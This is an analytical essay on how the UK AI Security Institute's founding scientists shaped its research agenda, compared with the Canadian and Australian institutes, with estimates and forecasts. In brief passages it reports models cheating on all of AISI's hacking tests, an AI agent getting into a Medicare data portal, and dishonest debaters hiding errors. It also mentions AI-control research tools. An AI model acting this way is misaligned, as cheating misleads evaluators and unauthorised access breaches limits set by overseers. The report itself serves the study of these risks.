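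Zollman's broader point about transient diversity held in all the models discussed. A later review, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, also argues that many factors that help teams solve problems work by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer.

AI safety institutes can run hacking tests hundreds of times, and the best AI models differ clearly from the worst, so sharing the results should do little harm. Research on controlling systems much more capable than today's is closer to the conditions in which Zollman's effect appears. Few people work on it, they have hardly any direct evidence, and nobody can yet tell which methods are best. This comparison is only a rough guide, since Rosenstock and colleagues warn that models like Zollman's match real research loosely at best.

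Zollman's main historical example has not held up well either. A bacterium causes most peptic ulcers, but for about 30 years researchers concentrated on stomach acid. The usual explanation is a 1954 study in which Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people because he used an unsuitable method. Zollman argued that this study had too much influence.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and found that scientists had already abandoned the bacterial theory. Early researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Meanwhile, surgery to reduce stomach acid seemed to work.

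The episode is poor evidence that sharing results widely does harm, but it shows how long a field can neglect the right answer. It also suggests that researchers may abandon a good idea because its first version was bad, so an alignment method that fails in its first trials might deserve a second attempt by someone else.

### Why institutes might want to overlap

Shared methods make the institutes' results comparable. AISI found in July 2026 that AI agents appeared more capable when testers let them use more computing power. Two institutes that set different computing limits could therefore give the same model different scores, and ministers comparing scores from different institutes would struggle to tell whether the models or the tests differed.

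Most institutes also can't afford to build everything themselves. Australia's institute has A$29.4 million for four years (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*), and Canada's started with C$50 million for five. Each gets a small fraction of AISI's £66 million a year. An engineer who rebuilds an existing testing tool also has less time to look for new dangers.

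Repeating a test is useful because different results suggest that somebody has made a mistake. Institutes can also use the same method but divide up the work. Canada's institute contributed the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu portions of a set of multilingual tests led by Singapore and Britain (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Question Period Note*, 2025).

If institutes share a flawed method, their agreement can look like confirmation when they have all made the same error. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its tests of hacking skills. Any institute that had copied those tests could have copied the problem too. It would be safer for institutes to share their results but use some different tests of the same danger.

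### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia are a useful comparison because neither institute has a chief scientist from a leading AI company, though Canada's has eminent academics close to it. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that most of the Canadian institute's outside research goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that received C$27 million to run an independent programme.

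| | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific or overall leader | Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, co-directors of the research programme | Kate Conroy, head of the institute |
| Background | A legal scholar at the Université de Montréal and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto | A philosopher who has worked in universities, government and industry |
| Main research lines, 2025 and 2026 | AI-generated content, misinformation, bias, AI agents, alignment and persuasion | Groups of interacting AI agents, alignment, better tests and harms in everyday life |
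| Who does much of the research | University researchers and the National Research Council | The institute's own specialists, the science agency CSIRO and outside partners |

Yoshua Bengio has had several chances to influence the Canadian programme. He chairs a government group that works with the institute on its research priorities, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* explains. The Logic reported that the programme would try to answer some of the questions in his international report. One of the programme's first grants went to a project he leads on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to CKOM.

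The programme doesn't look much like Bengio's own agenda. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme's co-directors said they would begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Two larger projects started in November 2025. One studies AI-generated material in the justice system, and the other studies AI models' bias against speakers of minority dialects.

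The next eight projects, announced in March 2026, came from the social sciences and humanities. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists studies of Indigenous governance of AI, the economics of certifying AI for professional work, and chatbots that appear to show empathy. Loss of human control is only one of the programme's many stated concerns.

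Bengio has had more success in getting money for his own research. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026) reports that Canada is investing C$150 million in his efforts to build safer AI, three times the institute's initial five-year budget. So a prominent scientist can change what a government funds without changing what its institute studies.

Conroy's plans for the Australian institute cover both immediate harms, especially to vulnerable people, and the risks of the most advanced systems. Conroy also leads work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*. The institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study groups of AI agents, and with CSIRO to study alignment.

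Much of this follows from what the government asked for. The minister told the institute to test new models, help regulators and represent Australia's interests in international AI governance. In November 2026 the government also proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent got into a Medicare data portal, as iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported. If Parliament creates one, the institute may have to spend more time on the regulator's questions, whatever Conroy's interests are.

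Other members of the network are harder to compare with Britain. The EU AI Office has to regulate a market, and that duty explains much of its work. Singapore's institute has about A$11 million a year and has helped to lead the tests in different languages, an obvious subject for a multilingual country. Both examples can be explained without the influence of an eminent scientist.

### Did they need a star to choose these topics?

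The Canadian projects weaken the case that Summerfield was responsible for AISI's work on persuasion. Four of the eight projects announced in March 2026 are about how AI affects people's beliefs or trust, and they rely on large experiments with human volunteers, as AISI does. Political scientists and psychologists evidently choose this subject and method without Summerfield in charge.

But AISI's study appeared in *Science* three months before CIFAR announced the grants, so the Canadian researchers may have been building on it. One project starts from the finding that a single conversation with a chatbot can change someone's political views, and examines the effect of repeated conversations. If the researchers were building on AISI's work, their projects are not evidence against Summerfield's influence.

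Alignment raises the same difficulty. The Australian institute works on it under a philosopher, which suggests that an institute doesn't need to be led by an alignment researcher to take up the subject. But the Australian institute opened in 2026, after AISI had launched the Alignment Project. The New York Times reports that Jade Leung had gone to Australia the year before to meet government leaders. The Australians may have chosen alignment partly because the British had already done so.

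None of the eight Canadian projects is about debate. This is only weak evidence that Irving brought debate to AISI, because CIFAR selected the projects for their social science and wouldn't have expected to fund much theoretical computer science.

The clearest differences between the institutes reflect national circumstances. Canada funds research on Indigenous data and bilingual misinformation, while Australia's institute helps regulators apply existing consumer and privacy law. The institutes' tests of advanced models are much more alike.

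### Where the similarities come from

Governments gave the institutes similar instructions. Canada and Australia both supported the declarations from the 2023 Bletchley Park and 2024 Seoul summits, which named many of the risks the institutes now study. The Canadian AI Safety Institute says its concerns include impersonation, fraud, dangerous systems and systems that "hinder human oversight". AISI has worked on all of these. Officials working from the same summit documents could have produced similar lists without any scientist's help.

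The international network, now officially called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then gave its members common projects. Australia's AI Safety Institute has joined exercises on how to test general-purpose models, how AI performs in different languages, and whether AI agents leak data or assist with fraud and cyberattacks. A small institute that takes part in every exercise has less time for its own topics.

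Some of these common projects come from countries other than Britain. Canada and Australia jointly lead the network's work on AI-generated content and published a research agenda for it in July 2025. They set a direction for the other members without needing a famous chief scientist.

Individual governments have also agreed to work together more closely. In October 2026 Canada and Britain promised regular exchanges on testing methods and said they would explore sharing staff and coordinating tests, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). AISI has also signed agreements with the American and Australian institutes, and in July 2026 it tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the Americans.

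AISI's free software probably makes testing more uniform. In April 2024, AISI released Inspect, a platform for testing language models. It later added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for running AI agents in isolation from other systems, and ControlArena, a library for experiments on controlling AI. Users can write their own tests, but the ready-made ones are quicker and cheaper to use, so an institute with few engineers has good reason to start with them. It is unclear how many other institutes use these tools.

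Staff ties explain the similarities between the British and American institutes better than they explain similarities elsewhere. Irving, Leung and Christiano had all worked at OpenAI, and the 2024 partnership between the institutes allowed exchanges of experts. Canada relies mostly on university researchers, and Conroy's known government work was for the air force and the state of Queensland. If these institutes resemble AISI, hiring from the same companies is unlikely to be the main reason.

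Shared funding also links the institutes' work, at least in alignment research. Canada agreed in July 2025 to put C$1 million into AISI's Alignment Project, whose agenda AISI largely set. This is only about 2% of the project's £27 million. One of the funded projects, on using game theory to guarantee the safety of advanced AI, belongs to Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto, according to CIFAR (2026). Jin also works on one of the eight projects in the Canadian programme.

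Private money connects organisations outside government in the same way. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funding Irving's new organisation and was an early donor to Bengio's LawZero. The two organisations have different research plans, so sharing a funder doesn't necessarily lead groups to study the same things. But if one funder lost interest in a subject, several groups could run short of money at the same time.

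Mandates and joint exercises have the best evidence of these causes, because governments and institutes have announced them publicly. They also apply to institutes with and without eminent leaders. Tools and funders may influence the choice of methods just as much, but nobody has shown how an institute's work changed after it adopted AISI's software or joined AISI's fund.

### How concentrated AI safety research is

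Company research on AI safety concentrates on a few topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and sorted those on safety and reliability into eight categories. It divided the credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, so a company that employed three of a paper's ten authors would get roughly three-tenths of the credit.

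| | Academic institutions | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |
| Safety and reliability as a share | 14% | 20% |

Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than the academic institutions did, but most of that work covered testing and alignment. They published little on policy, risks that appear after people start using a model, or the safety of AI agents.

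The institutes have covered some of these gaps. Australia monitors harms from AI in everyday use and studies groups of agents, Canada funds research on AI in courts and professions, and AISI has published many tests of agents. So the institutes may make the field more varied even if they resemble one another. But they also work on testing and alignment, the two areas where company research was already concentrated.

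These figures are fairly old for such a fast-moving field, and they exclude anything the companies kept private. Companies have probably published much more on agents since March 2025, because agents have become central to their products.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) instead ranked words in the titles and abstracts of AI safety papers, favouring words common in some papers but rare in the rest, and looked at which words appeared together. This is a reasonable way to find a field's main themes, but it can't show how many people work on each one. The study also found that the number of papers had grown steadily since 2016, though more papers don't necessarily mean more varied research.

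Neither study measured the institutes separately, and counting their publications would be misleading. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. An institute could assign half its staff to secret tests related to weapons and half to alignment, yet appear from its papers to study only alignment.

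## An estimate of how far leaders set the agenda

AISI's staff numbers, budget and job advertisements allow a rough estimate of how much of its work comes from its leaders, which publication counts can't show. On central assumptions, losing a chief scientist's help would reduce AISI's research output by about 1%. The better recruits such a person attracts would add about 2.5%. AISI's founding scientists were the most likely source of about an eighth of its research lines, or about a quarter of its spending if grants are included.

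These percentages don't add up to a total, because output and hiring affect how much research AISI does, while direction affects what the research is about. The ranges are wide because many of the inputs are judgements.

### Output

Studies of sudden deaths put the loss at 5 to 8% of each close collaborator's output. For an institute:

loss = share of staff who work closely with the leader × loss per collaborator

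If 20 of 100 equally productive researchers work closely with the leader, the institute loses 1 to 1.6% of its output.

A staff of 100 is realistic, since AISI had just over 100 technical staff by early 2026, according to DSIT, its parent department at the time. The figure of 20 is a judgement based on job advertisements. AISI told applicants in 2025 that Irving led the Alignment Team's research. In spring 2026 it named him as an adviser to its Model Transparency team, but its advertisements for the Human Influence and chemical and biological teams did not.

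| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close collaborators per 100 staff (judgement) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Loss per collaborator (from the studies) | 5% | 6.5% | 8% |
| Loss to the institute | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

The high case allows for the time Irving spent advising most of AISI's research teams. It is probably too high, since scientists who had little to do with a star researcher lost nothing when the star died. Another high case assumes that all 20 collaborators worked on problems very close to the leader's. Each might then lose about 17%, which would be a 3.4% loss for the institute, but the evidence for the 17% is much weaker.

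The estimate also depends on the staff total used. Counting policy and operations, AISI has grown from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. Using a total of 200 people halves the loss from 20 collaborators.

This estimate excludes the leader's own research. If the leader were one of 100 equally productive people, that research would add another 1%, nearly as much as the leader's effect on everyone else, although a good successor would make up for its loss.

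### Hiring

How much a leader adds by attracting recruits depends on whom the institute would have hired instead. If a brilliant researcher joins because of the chief scientist, but the runner-up was almost as good, the chief scientist has added very little by attracting them.

All the inputs in this table are judgements. They assume that a senior researcher produces as much as two average ones.

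| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior recruits who came because of the leader | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Output of the likely alternative, relative to the recruit | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Gain, in average researchers | 0.4 | 2.5 | 8 |

In the central case, five senior recruits do the work of ten average researchers. The people otherwise hired would have done the work of 7.5, so the gain is the work of 2.5 researchers, or 2.5% of a staff of 100.

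The 60% comes from evolutionary biology, where the average record of recruits improved by 64% after a star arrived, so the recruits a department would otherwise have hired were about 61% as good. AISI could also attract people with its budget, its access to models and its place in government, so the runner-up was probably better than that.

There is only indirect evidence for the number of recruits. At least four members of the Alignment Team followed Irving to Resolution, according to its launch announcement. That suggests they valued working with him, but they may have joined AISI for other reasons and left it for Resolution's money or its focus on theory.

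### Direction

AISI's published agenda, list of research areas and job advertisements together describe 12 lines of research. The table gives AISI's founding scientists a share of the credit for each line, where 1 means they were the most likely source of all of it.

| Research lines | Did ministers require them? | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, dual-use science, crime and autonomous systems (4 lines) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
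| Alignment | No | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Human influence | Only the broad theme | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Science of evaluations | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Control, safeguards, model transparency, drawing out models' full abilities, and society's resilience (5 lines) | No, or only the broad theme | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 12 | | ½ | 1½ | 3 |

The low case includes only work that passes all four tests of a leader's influence. Debate is the only candidate, and even for debate the comparison with other institutes is weak. The estimate that debate makes up half of AISI's in-house alignment research is a judgement, and is probably too high.

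The high estimate counts any line of research that resembles a leader's earlier work and began after that leader arrived. It therefore includes the science of evaluations, where AISI was developing a Bayesian method for predicting what models can do from limited data. The method resembles Gal's earlier work, but Bayesian methods are common in modern statistics, so the resemblance is weak evidence of his influence.

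The central case is a judgement that falls between the two. It gives leaders full credit for alignment, because Irving had worked on it for years and ministers hadn't asked for it. It gives them half credit for human influence, because the government set the theme and Summerfield probably shaped the method.

| Share credited to the founding scientists | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 lines | 4% | 13% | 25% |
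| The 8 lines that ministers did not require | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| Spending, including alignment grants | 3% | 27% | 38% |

### Mandated tests and grants

Four of the 12 lines are there because ministers wanted them. Kyle (2025) named weapons, cyberattacks and crime as examples in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, and the founding paper had already covered systems that act on their own. Leaving out these four lines raises the central estimate of the scientists' share from 13% to 19%. The higher figure is a better measure of how the scientists used the freedom they had.

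Leaders can also improve tests that ministers have ordered. If the scientists get a tenth of the credit for the four mandated lines, their share of all 12 rises to 16%. But the mandated lines are probably larger than average. By May 2025 AISI had built more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills alone. So counting every line equally tends to exaggerate the scientists' share of the in-house work.

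Grants have the opposite effect. AISI's budget of £66 million a year is £132 million over two years, or £11 million per research line if the lines cost the same. The £27 million Alignment Project raises the total to £159 million and alignment's part of it to £38 million. Adding half of the human influence line brings the central estimate to £43.5 million, or 27% of the total.

This calculation assumes that the grants cover two years and come on top of AISI's normal budget. The second assumption matters little, because the share would be about 30% if the grants came entirely out of that budget. Crediting the scientists with the whole fund matters more, because many other people also wanted governments to pay for alignment research. If the scientists get half the credit for the grants, the share falls to 19%.

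The scientists also influenced which projects got the money. Irving wrote that he and the Alignment Team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 very promising. The first round funded 60. Other reviewers would have chosen many of the same projects. If they had chosen differently in a fifth of cases (the fraction is a judgement), Irving and his team would have decided who received 12 grants worth about £5 million.

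Safety cases are missing from the table because AISI researches them across its teams. Irving founded the original safety case team, so leaving this work out understates his influence. Adding it as a thirteenth line with full credit would raise the central share from 13% to 19%.

### The assumptions that matter most

| Assumption | Central case | Alternative | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
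| AISI would have studied alignment without Irving | No | 50% chance | Share of lines falls from 13% to 8% |
| Alignment grants count | No | Yes, in full | Share rises from 13% to 27% |
| Output of the likely alternative recruit | 75% | 90% | Hiring gain falls from 2.5% to 1% |
| Close collaborators per 100 staff | 20 | 40 | Output loss rises from 1.3% to 2.6% |

The most important unknown is what AISI would have studied without Irving. Its Australian counterpart took up alignment under a philosopher, and the leading AI companies all work on it, so it is easy to defend a 50% chance that AISI would have taken it up too. It probably wouldn't have spent as much on alignment or worked on debate.

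Other people at AISI may also deserve some of the credit. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which has appointed AISI's former strategy principal Brigit Goebelbecker as its chief executive, says she played a central role in developing the institute's priorities. Employers usually praise the people they have just hired, but the claim is plausible because somebody has to turn a scientist's interests into posts and budgets. If Irving proposed an alignment fund and an official found the money, both were necessary, and we can't divide the credit between them by percentage.

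The estimate also treats the founding scientists as a group. Irving's own central share is 1 line in 12, or about 8%.

### What should happen after Irving's departure

The immediate damage from Irving's departure probably came from losing the people who left with him. If four senior researchers went, AISI lost the equivalent of eight average ones, or 8% of its output, until it filled their posts. If the replacements were 75% as good, the lasting loss would be 2%. The loss of Irving's advice should be smaller than the 1.3% in the central case, because he still advises AISI and, unlike a scientist who has died, keeps publishing.

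The probabilities in this forecast are judgements as of 5 December 2026.

| Forecast | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI publishes no new paper mainly about debate with a lead author on its own staff | During 2027 | 60% |
| AISI still has an alignment team | End of 2027 | 85% |
| Most of the 60 first-round grant projects have published alignment research | End of 2027 | 85% |
| AISI opens another round of alignment grants | End of 2027 | 65% |
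| AISI still tests models for hacking and for chemical and biological risks | End of 2028 | 95% |
| Someone who has never written a paper with Irving leads AISI's in-house alignment research | End of 2028 | 70% |

Debate is the topic most likely to fade, partly because Pfau has left. Benjamin Hilton, another coauthor of the debate safety case, is recruiting for a team that will study how AI agents could cause harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says the team will draw on expertise from the national security community and favour remedies the government is well placed to carry out. Irving advises this team too, so he may keep some influence over alignment at AISI even if debate disappears.

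Debate could also fade for scientific reasons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Irving described experiments Beth Barnes had run at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. If the honest debater suspected a mistake, the dishonest one could ask where it was. Irving said there was still no good solution, and that today's models can manage only a few turns of debate before their accuracy declines.

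The existing grants should outlast any change of leader, but another round is less certain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI shouldn't become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most critical asset and funding research could overstretch them.

It will be hard to tell how much of any change is due to Irving, since AISI also got a new parent department and new leaders that summer. The change of director may have been less abrupt than it looks, because de Zoete, according to UKTN, played a key role in setting up the institute.

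The Human Influence team is a useful comparison because Summerfield was still at AISI in mid-2026. If theoretical alignment research shrinks while the team continues its persuasion work, the departures are a likely cause. If both shrink and hacking tests grow, the new directors or ministers have probably changed the priorities. The comparison won't work if Summerfield also leaves.

### Whether newcomers should gain

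In the life sciences, outsiders published 8.6% more in a star's subfields after the star died. Irving's move will probably not give newcomers to alignment a similar opening, because he is still active in the field and has far more money to spend on it than he had at AISI. Part of Resolution's grant is for funding alignment research elsewhere, so outsiders may still want his approval.

Newcomers have a better chance inside AISI. The institute needs senior researchers, and whoever takes over will have vacancies to fill. Resolution plans to hire experienced people and doesn't currently intend to recruit those who need a lot of mentoring, so it should compete with AISI less for promising junior researchers than for the senior people who could train them.

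A new research director could use those vacancies to change the agenda quickly. But if AISI fills them with specialists in the risks of AI agents before it appoints a director, the director will have much less freedom to change the agenda.

### If AI agents carry out the experiments

The estimate so far assumes that people do the research. AI agents can now do a growing share of it, which may make the choice of questions more important.

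Resolution's founders are counting on this. When they launched the organisation in mid-2026, they wrote that coding agents had improved so quickly since late 2025 that automated experiments were now feasible. AI models had also made progress in mathematical research and had recently disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

The founders thought models were weaker at judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. People learn this judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring, and the founders were certain that models did not yet have as much of it as the best human researchers. They also warned that mistakes are very hard to catch in work that depends on it. They therefore plan to rely on human experts' sense of which research is promising, and to check results against both theory and experiment. Models have improved since then, so the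 gap may be smaller now.

In an invented example, a project takes one week to choose a question and nine weeks to run the experiments. If AI agents cut the experiments to one week, choosing the question takes up half the project instead of a tenth. In 100 weeks a team could finish 50 projects instead of 10, but somebody would have to choose 50 questions. A chief scientist with good judgement would become more valuable, though one who insisted on approving every question would delay the whole team.

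Faster experiments can also make a leader's choices less important. If a team can try ten questions in the time it used to spend on one, a bad choice wastes little time, and junior researchers can test ideas that the chief scientist dislikes. This works best for problems where a clear score shows which methods failed. It works less well for research on controlling systems much more capable than today's, because a method can do well on current models and fail on later ones. A respected scientist's judgement will probably continue to matter most in that research.

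Agents could also change an institute's agenda without anyone deciding to. If 10 of an institute's 100 researchers work on alignment, and agents triple their output but don't help the other teams, alignment's share of the institute's output rises from 10% to 25% (30 out of 120). At AISI, persuasion research's share might fall because experiments on human volunteers are harder to speed up.

Headcount would then be a poor guide to the agenda, and whoever allocates computing power would have more influence than the staff list suggests. At Resolution, Irving plans to share that kind of power with a handful of research directors, who will report to him but have substantial autonomy over their teams' direction and hiring. That seems sensible, because agents could repeat one person's mistake across dozens of projects before anyone noticed.
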